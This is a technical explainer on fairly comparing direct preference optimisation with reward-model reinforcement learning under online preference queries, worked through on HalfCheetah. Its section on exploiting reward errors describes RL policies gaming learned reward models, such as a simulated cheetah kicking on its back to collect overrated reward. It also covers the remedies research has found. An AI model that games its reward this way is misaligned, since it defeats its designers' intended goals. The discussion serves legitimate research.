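# Comparing direct preference optimisation with reward-model reinforcement learning fairly when both can query preferences online

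## What is being compared

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent from comparisons. A person or a program picks the better of two pieces of the agent's behaviour, and the training procedure uses many such choices to learn a policy, the rule by which the agent acts. The approach suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A hand-written reward often captures the task only roughly, and the robot then earns the reward without doing what anyone wanted.

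A policy can be trained from preference comparisons in two ways. One is to fit a reward model to the comparisons and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on it. The other is to adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. An experiment to test which works better in continuous control, when both can request new comparisons during training, can easily vary something besides the method, usually the data. The field's terminology does not make such changes obvious.

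### The running example

HalfCheetah is a simulated robot and one of the standard tasks in this literature. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the task's documentation page, describes a two-dimensional machine of nine body parts that has to run to the right as fast as possible. The terms that matter later all have a concrete meaning here:

- The **state** is what the agent receives at each step: 17 numbers for the positions and velocities of the body parts. (Strictly this is an observation, since by default it leaves out how far the robot has travelled.)
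- The **action** is the agent's reply: six torques, each between −1 and 1, on the joints of the thighs, shins and feet. The simulator then advances by 0.05 seconds.
- The **policy** maps a state to a probability distribution over actions.
- A **trajectory** is the states and actions of a whole episode. HalfCheetah never ends an episode early, so that is 1,000 steps by default, or 50 simulated seconds.
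- A **segment** is a short stretch of a trajectory. Christiano and colleagues used segments of 1.5 seconds in their robot tasks, which comes to 30 steps at HalfCheetah's current step length.

The task also has a reward at every step, equal to the forward velocity in metres per second minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. The **true return** is the total reward over the episode. A cheetah that averages 3 metres per second with an average torque penalty of 0.3 per step has an average reward of 2.7 per step, or a true return of 2,700 over 1,000 steps. In preference learning, the reward is hidden from the agent, which receives only the answers of a **preference oracle**. The oracle may be a person, an AI model or a program that reads the hidden reward.

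A **query** is one pair of behaviours put to the oracle, and a **binary answer** is a single vote for one of the two. They need to be counted separately because one query can require many binary answers. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), which presents a direct method for control, put every pair to a simulated oracle 50 times and used the share of votes, so each query required 50 binary answers.

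### From returns to preferences

Nearly everything in this area rests on one assumption about how the oracle answers. The Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of preferring behaviour A to behaviour B a logistic function of the difference in their returns. In the form that Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, use, with R for return:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · [R(A) − R(B)]))

The number c is the expertise factor. At c = 0 the oracle chooses at random, and as c grows it comes close to always choosing the higher return. The link function turns the return difference into a probability, and is usually the logistic function.

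If one 30-step segment of HalfCheetah (A) earns 2.0 per step and another (B) earns 1.9, their returns are 60 and 57. With c = 1, the oracle prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.95. With c = 0.1, the probability is only about 0.57.

Over a whole episode, the same two gaits have returns of 2,000 and 1,900. The difference is 100, so even with c = 0.1 the oracle picks A more than 99.99 per cent of the time. An expertise factor therefore means little unless the experimenter also states the units of the reward and the length of the behaviour being compared. If one method queries on segments and the other on trajectories, the same c gives them oracles of very different consistency.

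The formula depends only on the difference in returns. Adding a constant to every step's reward does not change preferences between segments of equal length, so comparing such segments cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

### The two routes

Reward-model RL uses preferences to train an intermediate network, the reward model, which then supplies the reward for training the policy. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. The policy acted in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improved it against predicted reward. A human compared pairs of segments from those episodes. The reward model learned to predict the human's choices under the Bradley-Terry assumption. The reward model scores every step, including the great majority that nobody compared, so the method needs few labels. Raters gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the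 agent's interactions with the environment.

A direct method has no separate reward network. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO for language models. The policy starts as a copy of a reference policy, and training makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely, relative to the reference, and the rejected one less likely. The logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference's serves as the reward, so the policy can be trained with a classification loss on labelled pairs. The original DPO uses a dataset collected beforehand. Online DPO applies the same update to new pairs that the current policy has produced and the oracle has just labelled.

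DPO is one of several direct methods, and a bad result for DPO is not necessarily a bad result for the others. Zhang and Ying's method, for example, shifts the policy's parameters in a random direction, uses the oracle to compare the behaviour before and after the shift, and takes a majority vote to decide whether to move the parameters in that direction or the opposite one.

### Three kinds of access

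Direct preference optimisation and reward-model reinforcement learning can each run with different access to the environment and to the preference oracle. Below, "rollout" means a run of the current policy in the environment.

| Access during training | New rollouts | New labels | Reward-model RL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged data only | No | No | Fits a reward model, scores logged behaviour with it, trains on the result | Trains on the labelled pairs |
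| Fixed labels, new rollouts | Yes | No | Fits a reward model once, then improves the policy in the environment | Gains nothing from the rollouts, unless some learned model labels them |
| Online queries | Yes | Yes | Refits the reward model as the policy changes | Becomes Online DPO |

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setting with logged data only, where the learner gets a small set of labelled segment pairs and a much larger set of unlabelled trajectories, all recorded earlier by some other policy. Even in this setting the two methods are not on quite equal terms, because a reward model can score the unlabelled trajectories so that they can be used in training, while plain DPO has no use for them except perhaps to train its reference policy by imitation.

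The standard arrangement for language models combines fixed labels with new rollouts. Developers collect comparisons once, fit a reward model, and use it to score new text generated by the policy. In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues instead queried preferences online, collecting labels throughout training.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "online", which writers apply to both of the arrangements that allow rollouts. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it for learning from samples of the current policy, whether or not anyone labels new data, and gives the original language-model pipeline as the example. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also defines online preference optimisation by data "refreshed from the current policy". *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of differences between the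 two methods, which lists classic reward-model training as "online" and DPO as "offline". This is accurate for the standard versions, but it treats data access as a property of the algorithm, even though the same survey also covers online variants of DPO. In what follows, "online queries" always means new questions to the preference oracle about behaviour the learner has just produced.

### Why mixed access misleads

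Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone trains DPO on 700 logged pairs and reaches a true return of 2,000 on HalfCheetah, then trains reward-model RL with 700 queries spread over the run and reaches 4,000. Matching the label counts does not make this comparison fair, because reward-model RL got labels on behaviour from its own improving policy, while DPO got labels on whatever behaviour the logs contained. The method and the fresh data each account for some of the gap, and the experimenter cannot tell from these two runs how much each contributed.

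Fresh data can account for a large share of the difference. Christiano and colleagues tested this within their own method by gathering all the queries at the start of training instead of throughout. On the simulated robots, they gave each version 700 labels generated by a program and averaged five runs. The version without online queries did poorly. They attribute this to the policy moving into parts of the state space that the early comparisons never covered, where the reward model has learned only part of the true reward. On the Atari game Pong, training without online queries sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys.

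Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of sampling more cleanly, though for language models. They used the same loss function throughout, a close relative of DPO's, and changed only whether the pairs came from a fixed dataset or from the current policy. At an equal distance from the starting model, training on the policy's own samples gave better results on all four datasets. They pooled results from a sweep of settings for the fixed-data version and barely tuned the online version, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

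A preference model fitted to the same original comparisons judged the new pairs, so the experiment added no new human labels. It therefore belongs in the category of fixed labels with new rollouts, and it does not show how much genuinely new answers from an oracle would have added.

Fresh data may help a reward model and a DPO policy by different amounts, so an experimenter can't estimate its benefit for one method and subtract that from the other's score. The safe design is to run both methods with the same access to preference queries. To measure the effect of access as well, the experimenter can run each method under each kind of access.

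### The test tasks

Most experiments draw on a few public collections of simulated tasks. One is Gymnasium, a standard interface with a set of environments (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Gymnasium*), which includes HalfCheetah and other robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. These tasks vary a lot in difficulty. The two-legged Humanoid robot needs 17 torques and returns 348 numbers per step (Farama Foundation, *Humanoid*), so a ranking of methods on HalfCheetah may not hold on Humanoid.

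The DeepMind Control Suite is also known in this field mostly for locomotion, while Meta-World covers manipulation by a robot arm. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, uses walking tasks for a two-legged and a four-legged robot from the Control Suite, and pressing a button and sweeping an object into place from Meta-World. It scores the walkers by return and the arm by success rate. D4RL is a collection of recorded behaviour, some of it from HalfCheetah, for learning without any interaction. It suits experiments with logged data only, because fixed recordings cannot by themselves supply the new behaviour that online queries need.

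All of these come with a reward function, which the experimenter hides from the learner. The hidden reward then does two jobs. A program can read it to answer queries instantly, and the experimenter can use it to score the finished policy. Lee and colleagues divide the average return of the preference-trained agent by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so that 1 means the agent lost nothing by learning from comparisons. (How far such a program resembles a human judge is another matter.)

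Hiding the reward takes some care. In several of the Gym robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, an episode ended when the robot fell over, which gives the learner information about the goal without any query. They replaced those endings with a penalty in the hidden reward. HalfCheetah does not have this problem, but its default reward includes a torque penalty. Their raters were told only that "the robot should move to the right as fast as possible", and a person watching a clip cannot see torques, so they dropped that penalty too. A program that reads the default reward takes torques into account, so results with and without the penalty come from slightly different tasks.

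### How control differs from language-model tuning

DPO came out of language-model tuning, and much of the evidence about it still does. Several things change when the policy drives a robot.

DPO in its standard form can treat a language model's entire response as one action, as Xiao and colleagues note. A HalfCheetah trajectory contains 1,000 actions, and its log-probability ratio is a sum over all of them. If each action's log-probability shifts by only 0.01 in the same direction, the total shifts by 10, which multiplies the probability ratio by about 22,000. Assmus and colleagues varied the episode length and found that with longer episodes, Online DPO's final reward per step fell on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but rose on Ant, a four-legged robot, so length is not the only factor.

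The environment also has its own dynamics. When a language model picks a word, the next state is the text with that word added, whereas a robot's next state depends on physics and often on chance. Zhang and Ying point out that DPO relies on writing the optimal policy as an explicit function of the reward, and that this works only for one-step decisions or deterministic environments. Assmus and colleagues add that both trajectories in a pair have to start from the same state, which a shared prompt ensures in language but which isn't guaranteed in control. HalfCheetah is a mild case, since the only randomness its documentation describes is in the starting position and velocity.

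A language model assigns probabilities to a finite list of words, whereas a control policy assigns a density, which has no upper limit, to a continuous range of torques. If a policy already applies a torque almost exactly, a tenfold increase in precision hardly changes how the robot runs, but it raises the log-density of that torque at the centre of the distribution by 2.3, which counts as reward in DPO.

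Finally, a language model is already fluent when preference learning begins, and DPO uses that model as its reference policy. Assmus and colleagues instead started their robots from random parameters. Lee and colleagues explain that a random policy covers few states and does nothing coherent, so the oracle's comparisons carry little information. This affects both methods, but DPO has an extra difficulty because a fixed random reference would keep pulling the policy back towards random behaviour. The experimenter can update the reference during training or provide a warm start, which is a policy that earlier training, such as imitation, has made passable.

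## Build the reward-model side

Today's online reward-model learners are still versions of the loop that Christiano and colleagues ran in 2017. Later work reduced the labels and simulation that the loop needs. An experimenter who omits those improvements and finds that a direct method wins has learned little about reward models.

### The basic loop

On HalfCheetah, one round goes like this:

1. The current policy runs in the simulator, and the program stores the states and actions.
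2. The program cuts pairs of 30-step segments out of the stored trajectories and sends some of them to the preference oracle.
3. The oracle picks one segment from each pair, and its answers join those from earlier rounds.
4. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy against the predicted reward.

The reward model is a neural network that takes one state and one action and outputs one number. Adding up its outputs over a segment gives a predicted return. Putting predicted returns in place of true ones in the Bradley-Terry formula gives P̂, the predicted probability that the oracle prefers one segment to the other. The expertise factor drops out because the network can absorb it into the scale of its outputs. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the predictions and the answers:

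loss = −Σ [μ(A) · log P̂(A preferred to B) + μ(B) · log P̂(B preferred to A)]

The sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the oracle chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0, while a tie sets both to 0.5. If the model predicts a return of 1.2 for A and 0.7 for B, P̂ is 0.62, and the pair adds 0.47 to the loss if the oracle chose A and 0.97 if it chose B. Reducing the loss raises the predicted reward along the preferred segment and lowers it along the other. The labels don't show which of the 30 steps mattered, so the network has to learn that from many segments that share some behaviour and differ in the rest.

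A few hundred labels are very little data for a neural network, so Christiano and colleagues added several safeguards. They trained three networks, each on a separate random resample of the answers, then normalised and averaged the outputs. For each network they held out about 37 per cent of the data and adjusted the regularisation to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also assumed that the rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time. When the rater mislabels a pair on which the model predicts a difference of 10, this assumption reduces the loss from about 10, which is enough to distort the fit, to about 3.

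The timing of the queries matters. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" took its first comparisons from an untrained policy's behaviour, then reduced the labelling rate in inverse proportion to the number of steps taken. The early labels gave the policy an initial signal to learn from, and the later ones let the reward model adapt to states the policy had only just reached.

They trained the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an on-policy algorithm, which learns from the current policy's own data and then discards it. They chose it because the reward keeps changing as the reward model is refitted. With 700 labels, the method came close to reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight simulated robot tasks. With 1,400, it did slightly better than reinforcement learning on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave the policy more guidance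 along the way. Labels from people were half to fully as efficient as labels from a program.

### What PEBBLE changed

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept the loop and the loss but dealt with two sources of waste. One was the early queries, which go on the aimless movements of a random policy. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of exploration that uses no labels at all. The agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, computed as the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest state in its memory. A HalfCheetah that has spent 10,000 steps this way will probably have lurched in both directions and fallen on its back, which gives the oracle something to choose between. (The direct side could use the same head start, so this exploration counts as a resource as well as a part of the method.)

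The other source of waste was on-policy learning, which discards most of the simulated experience. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores every transition in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. SAC's critic estimates the future return of an action, and its actor shifts towards actions with high estimates while staying fairly random. The critic's training target is the stored reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

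That target becomes outdated when the reward model changes. Suppose the model gave 0.8 to a step in which the cheetah skidded on its head, and after 200 more answers it gives −0.5 to the same step. The buffer still holds 0.8, so the critic keeps learning to assign a high value to skidding. PEBBLE fixes this by relabelling, which means recomputing the reward of every transition in the buffer after each update of the reward model. This requires no new simulation or queries.

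Lee and colleagues tested the method with a program as the oracle and ten runs per task. For comparison, they rebuilt the 2017 method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer on-policy algorithm, and called it Preference PPO, often shortened to PrefPPO in later papers. On three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk), PEBBLE with 1,400 queries matched SAC trained on the true reward, but PrefPPO with up to 2,100 queries did not match PPO trained on the true reward. The two systems differ in several ways, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of any single part.

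The ablation on Quadruped-walk is more informative. With 1,400 queries, relabelling improved the result by a wide margin, and exploration before the first query improved it further. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six Meta-World arm tasks. With people answering the queries, Lee and colleagues taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip in 50 queries. Christiano and colleagues had used 900, though neither team scored the flips.

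### What a current baseline looks like

PEBBLE's scores are outdated, but its design is still the usual starting point. *PRIMT* (2025), which takes feedback from foundation models, runs every method in its comparison on a PEBBLE backbone, with 100-step segments and up to 20,000 labels. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares its method, which learns from ratings, with PEBBLE and two successors on six Control Suite tasks.

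Most of those successors each change one part of the loop. SURF generates extra labels for pairs that nobody has compared. QPA draws its queries from recent experience, so the answers concern the policy's current behaviour, and also trains the policy more often on recent data. RUNE gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where the ensemble's reward predictions disagree. Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) also adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting critic fits the preferences. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) adds RIME, which filters out answers that look wrong, and MTPL, which learns from ties.

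Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, report the largest gains on arm tasks. Their method favours pairs of segments in which the gripper moves a lot and in different directions, because a rater can hardly choose between two clips of a stationary arm. It also rewards the agent for visiting places that are common in the compared segments but rare in its own experience. They added both parts to PEBBLE and to MRN and ran each method five times on six Meta-World tasks. The average success rates were:

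| Method | 500,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| QPA | 45% | 53% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| RUNE | 56% | 60% |
| RUNE on MRN | 59% | 70% |
| SENIOR on PEBBLE | 76% | 86% |
| SENIOR on MRN | 88% | 97% |

These figures come from SENIOR's inventors, who used few queries: 250 on four of the tasks and 1,000 on the other two. *PB2* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) puts the usual requirement for such tasks at 2,000 to 3,000 queries, so PEBBLE's 53 per cent does not contradict its earlier success on Meta-World. The oracle also made no errors, and success fell sharply when Ni and colleagues made 10 per cent of the answers wrong on two tasks. HalfCheetah has no gripper, so SENIOR would need a different measure of movement there.

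PB2 trains three agents on locomotion tasks with one shared reward model. One agent, the anchor, pursues only the predicted reward. The other two also get a bonus for behaviour that a classifier can tell apart from the rest, if their predicted return is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's. Queries then compare behaviour from different agents, which is easier to judge than two attempts by the same agent. The experiments allowed 100 queries on Cheetah-run and Walker-walk, 250 on Walker-run and 1,000 on Quadruped-walk, with 50-step segments and ten runs.

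How much this helps depends on the oracle. When the oracle always chose the option with the higher return, PB2 and QPA did about equally well. When it answered at random on pairs whose returns differed by less than 10 per cent, PB2 reached a return of about 750 on Walker-walk, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. Driss and colleagues also tried replacing the bonus with an ensemble of reward models, one for each agent, but this did not provide the same diversity, and the result was much like QPA's.

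Two newer systems differ more from the basic loop. *UBP2* (2026) learns a model of the environment's dynamics and plans towards behaviour whose outcome is uncertain. *SPEAR* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the oracle and predicts which pairs that model will be able to answer, since it may abstain. Neither is the natural choice to compare with a direct method on HalfCheetah, because a learned dynamics model or a different oracle would add another difference between the two sides.

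For a HalfCheetah experiment with a few hundred queries, PEBBLE with QPA's sampling of recent behaviour is a reasonable default. PB2 is worth the extra training if the oracle makes mistakes on close pairs. For an arm task, SENIOR is the stronger choice on current evidence.

### How a policy exploits errors in the reward

A learned reward is the true reward plus an error that varies across states and actions. Reinforcement learning can raise this sum by earning more true reward or by moving to states that the model overrates. The harder it optimises, the more of these overrated states it finds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a good fit to the preference data does not guarantee that maximising the fitted reward will improve the true one.

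Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give a formula for when this starts to hurt. Their agent is a planner, which simulates many candidate action sequences and gives each a weight proportional to exp(η · predicted return). A larger η means a harder search. Then

d(average true return) / dη = covariance of true and predicted return

where the average and the covariance both use the current weights. Searching harder helps as long as predicted and true return rise together among the plans that the planner already favours. Once that stops, searching harder lowers the true return. A test on held-out labels can miss the change completely, because those pairs come from the old data and not from the planner's favourites.

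In these experiments the reward model was frozen. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, it had been trained on 2,000 pairs of recorded segments labelled by crowd workers, and the planner started from a policy that imitated the recorded behaviour. On HalfCheetah, searching harder against the learned reward cut the true return from 480 to 262, while the same search against the true reward raised it from 884 to 980. On Hopper, the return fell from 468 to 356 with the learned reward, but it also fell with the true reward, from 575 to 396, because the planner searched only 20 steps ahead and the robot toppled after that. The HalfCheetah result is therefore clearer evidence that the planner exploited the reward model.

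Accurate labels did not prevent the problem. In a drawer-opening task, one of the two researchers labelled 300 pairs and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 per cent of the pairs they decided. With hard search, the planner failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, although the imitating policy opened it every time without search. The size of these losses may not carry over to SAC, which trains a policy instead of planning, but the same mechanism applies because SAC also maximises a predicted return.

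A reward model frozen after its first batch of labels is the most vulnerable to exploitation by the policy. Suppose that in the first segments of HalfCheetah, fast leg movement usually goes with moving forward, so a model that rewards fast leg movement fits the labels well. The policy then learns to lie on its back and kick, which appeared in none of the early pairs. Because the model is frozen, no new labels can correct the high reward it predicts for this behaviour, and further training only makes the policy kick faster.

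With online queries, the kicking soon appears in a queried pair. Suppose the model predicts a return of 6 for a segment of kicking and 3 for a slow run, and the oracle prefers the run. The model had assigned that choice a probability of only 0.05, so the pair adds about 3 to the loss, and its gradient with respect to the difference in predicted returns is about 20 times as large as if the oracle had agreed. Confident mistakes therefore get the largest corrections, but only if they are queried. After the refit, relabelling lowers the reward of every stored transition that involved kicking. Bakshi and Bose similarly found that labelling the planner's own trajectories helped more than any other remedy they tried.

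*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) turns this kind of repair into a method. The method starts from a flawed, hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. Each round trains a policy on the corrected reward and collects preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy. The ordinary loss can fix a wrongly ranked pair by raising the better trajectory's reward or by lowering the worse one's. Added penalties keep the correction near zero on the better trajectory, and on pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly, so the correction mostly affects behaviour that the original reward scored too highly. On a set of tasks known for exploitable rewards, the method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch and needed far fewer preferences.

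Online queries reveal when the reward model overrates a behaviour, because the policy adopts that behaviour and it appears in the next queries. But the policy avoids behaviours the model underrates, so no query ever exposes those errors. In a small maze example from Driss and colleagues, QPA was still stuck in a poor region after 20 queries, while one of PB2's three agents had found the way to the goal.

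### Choices that weaken the baseline

Freezing the reward model is the most damaging choice, and some papers that compare the two routes do it, including Zhang and Ying's. A milder problem, which is easy to overlook, is that the reward model stops updating partway through training because the queries run out. Ni and colleagues ran a query session every 5,000 steps, with 5 to 20 queries each, so their budgets ran out roughly 125,000 to 500,000 steps into runs of a million. After that, even an online baseline has a frozen reward model. Spreading the same number of queries over the whole run, at a falling rate, avoids this.

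Labels on whole trajectories are another handicap. A single label covering about 1,000 steps doesn't show where the better cheetah gained its lead, and it is too easy to fit. If the model rates one gait only 0.01 per step above another, the predicted returns differ by 10 over the episode and the loss is almost zero, so training does little more to refine the rewards for individual steps. Over 30 steps, the same gap adds up to 0.3, which gives a predicted preference of 0.57 and a loss large enough to keep refining them.

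Very short segments are no better. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE learned less from labels on single steps than from labels on longer segments. In Christiano and colleagues' tests, longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, so the best length depends on whether the budget counts queries or viewing time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately chose whole trajectories because people may not judge a short segment by its reward alone. But using whole trajectories merely to match the direct side may handicap the reward model, so experimenters should at least try segments of about 50 steps, the length used in both SENIOR and PB2.

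The last choice to check is whether an off-policy learner relabels its replay buffer. SAC needs to when its reward model changes, because otherwise the critic trains on a mixture of rewards from every version of the model so far, including versions that later preference answers have corrected. PrefPPO does not need to relabel because it discards old data, but discarding data means it needs more simulation steps.

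## Build the direct side

DPO is the obvious direct method to compare with a reward model. The derivation of its loss requires a shared start state and a deterministic environment. The direct methods designed for control each replace some of DPO's requirements with a different assumption.

### DPO for a single decision

Lambert goes through the language-model version line by line in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a textbook chapter. The policy π sees a prompt x and produces a response y. Training should raise the reward r without moving the policy far from the reference policy π_ref, so the objective is to maximise the average of

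r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and β is the price of moving. The best policy has a closed form:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. DPO can therefore fit the policy to the oracle's answers by minimising

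loss = −log σ(β · [log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected one])

where σ is the logistic function. Lambert describes this as fitting an implicit reward model.

### The same derivation over an episode

A HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 decisions, so the objective becomes the return minus β times the sum of 1,000 log-ratios. Let V(s) be the highest value of this objective that a policy can expect from state s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the same quantity once the agent has taken action a, which equals that step's reward plus the average V of the next state. (Both also depend on how many steps remain, which the notation leaves out.) Each step is then a single decision with Q as its reward, and V(s) takes the place of β · log Z. The best policy satisfies

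β · log[π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*From r to Q* (2024) derives this relation for language models by treating each word as a step, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves the same step-by-step relation. The right-hand side is the action's advantage, which measures how good the action is compared with what the agent could expect in that state.

DPO needs the sum over a whole trajectory. Replacing Q with the reward plus the average next V makes most of the values cancel between neighbouring steps. With R for the return and s₀ for the first state, what remains is

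β · (sum of log-ratios) = R − V(s₀) − (sum of luck)

where the luck at each step is the V of the state the robot actually reached minus the average V over the states it could have reached. *2D-DPO* (2024) writes out this sum for language models, where the luck term is missing because adding a word to a text always gives the same new text.

Subtracting one trajectory's equation from the other's gives the quantity in DPO's loss:

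β · [log-ratios of A − log-ratios of B] = [R(A) − R(B)] − [V(start of A) − V(start of B)] − [luck of A − luck of B]

The oracle's answers depend only on the first bracket on the right. DPO is therefore exact if the other two are zero.

The expertise factor c only rescales the reward, because the oracle multiplies return differences by c. Each unit of KL divergence therefore carries a penalty of β/c units of true return. For episodes of 1,000 steps, Assmus and colleagues used β = 0.1 and c = 0.01, which gives a penalty of 10.

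### When the extra terms matter

The start-state term is easy to remove in a simulator. Resetting the environment with the same random seed before each rollout gives both trajectories the same first state, so V(s₀) cancels. The term is small on HalfCheetah but matters more for a robot that sometimes starts on its feet and sometimes on its back. The trajectory that starts standing usually wins the comparison, and DPO then makes its actions more likely, whether or not they were good.

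Randomness in the environment is harder to handle. Suppose someone shoves a walking robot at random moments. In trajectory A, a shove knocks the robot over and the return is 1,000. In trajectory B, the robot makes similar movements but isn't shoved, and the return is 2,000. Nearly all of the difference is luck, but the DPO update still raises the probability of B's actions relative to A's. More queries don't reliably remove this error, because the loss has no term for luck. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) extends DPO to many steps only for deterministic transitions. The policy's own random choice of actions is harmless, since the log-ratios account for it.

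Segments leave another remainder. For a segment the sum does not run to the end of the episode, so the value of the final state stays in:

β · (sum of log-ratios) = segment return + V(end) − V(start) − (sum of luck)

Suppose two 30-step segments of HalfCheetah start from the same state. In A, the cheetah earns 60 with a lunge that leaves it on its back, where it can expect only 400 more. In B, it earns 57 and is still running, with 1,800 more expected. An oracle that adds up the rewards in each segment labels A as better, so DPO trained on such labels teaches the cheetah to lunge. The best policy would have a far higher log-ratio sum on B, because B's expected total is 1,857, compared with 460 for A.

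### How noisy the log-ratio is

A trajectory's summed log-ratio is noisy, even on HalfCheetah with matched starts. Suppose training has shifted the mean of a Gaussian policy by 0.1 standard deviations for each of the six torques, at every step. If a sampled torque lies z standard deviations above the reference policy's mean, its log-ratio is 0.1z − 0.005. Since z has a standard deviation of 1, each torque adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

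An episode has 6,000 sampled torques. The variances of their log-ratios add up to 60, so the summed log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 7.7. The difference between the sums for two independent trajectories has a standard deviation of about 11, or 1.1 after multiplying by β = 0.1. A small shift in the policy produces this spread. Assmus and colleagues gave their HalfCheetah policy an initial standard deviation of about 0.27, so a shift of a tenth of that is a torque of 0.027 on a scale from −1 to 1.

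A difference of 1.1 inside the logistic function gives a predicted preference of 0.75. With c = 0.01, the oracle's preference would reach 0.75 only if the returns differed by 110. The two gaits compared earlier, with returns of 2,000 and 1,900, differ by only 100. These variations would match real differences in return if the policy were exactly optimal and the environment deterministic, but during training they mostly don't.

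Lowering β does not solve the problem, because it shrinks the useful part of the difference by the same factor. Comparing shorter stretches of behaviour helps, since the same shift gives a standard deviation of only 0.24 for two 50-step segments, but using segments brings back the end-state problem.

### The Online DPO loop

One round of Online DPO on HalfCheetah goes as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy as the reference policy.
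2. Run the current policy for several episodes, with matched starts where possible, and store the states and actions.
3. Pair the trajectories and put each pair to the preference oracle.
4. Compute both log-ratio sums for each pair and take a few gradient steps on the DPO loss.
5. Start the next round with the improved policy.

If the oracle gives several binary answers to a query, the loss can use the fraction p that favour A:

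loss = −[p · log σ(βΔ) + (1 − p) · log σ(−βΔ)]

where Δ is A's log-ratio sum minus B's. Zhang and Ying did this with 101 votes per query. They ran one pair of trajectories per round for 1,000 rounds. Assmus and colleagues ran 10 trajectories per round for 100 rounds and compared every trajectory with every other, which makes 45 pairs. Those 45 pairs contain much less information than 45 separate pairs would, because they share the same 10 trajectories.

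Step 1 updates the reference every round. The alternative is to keep the initial policy as the reference throughout, which is common for language models but leads to large penalties in control. The shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the last example amounts to a KL divergence of 30 over an episode. With β at 10 units of return per unit of divergence, the penalty is 300. A shift of half a standard deviation brings a penalty of 7,500, while the better of the two gaits earns only 2,000 in total. An experimenter who wants a fixed reference therefore needs a much smaller β or a very good warm start.

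If the reference is updated every round, β limits how far the policy moves in each round instead of in total. For a single decision, ten rounds at β = 0.1 move the policy as far as one round at β = 0.01, if each round reaches its optimum. The drawback is that old labels become less useful. Under a fixed reference, every labelled pair helps to fit the same implicit reward. After an update, the log-ratios start again from zero, so training on an old pair pushes the policy a second time for the same label. The choice of reference therefore also affects how many queries the direct side needs, whereas a reward model can reuse all its labels.

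Assmus and colleagues tested both a fixed and an updated reference on a language model they were training to write less toxic text, and the fixed reference did better. But they measured toxicity against distance from the original model, so staying close to that model was part of the goal. In control tasks only the true return counts, so updating the reference is the better default.

The probability of the preferred behaviour is also worth monitoring, because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected log-ratios. Lambert describes how training often lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected one faster. A robot policy may then drift towards torques that appeared in neither trajectory. Logging the two log-ratios separately shows whether both are falling.

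### Direct methods built for control

Six direct methods avoid some of these limits:

| Method | What the oracle compares | DPO requirement it removes | What it assumes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive preference learning (CPL) | Segments | Same start, no chance, whole trajectories | The oracle judges actions by their advantage under the best policy |
| Policy-labelled preference learning (PPL) | Segments | Same start, no chance, whole trajectories | The oracle also takes into account which policy was acting, and the learner knows that policy |
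| Zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG) | Trajectories from two policies | Same start, no chance | A known link function and several votes per query |
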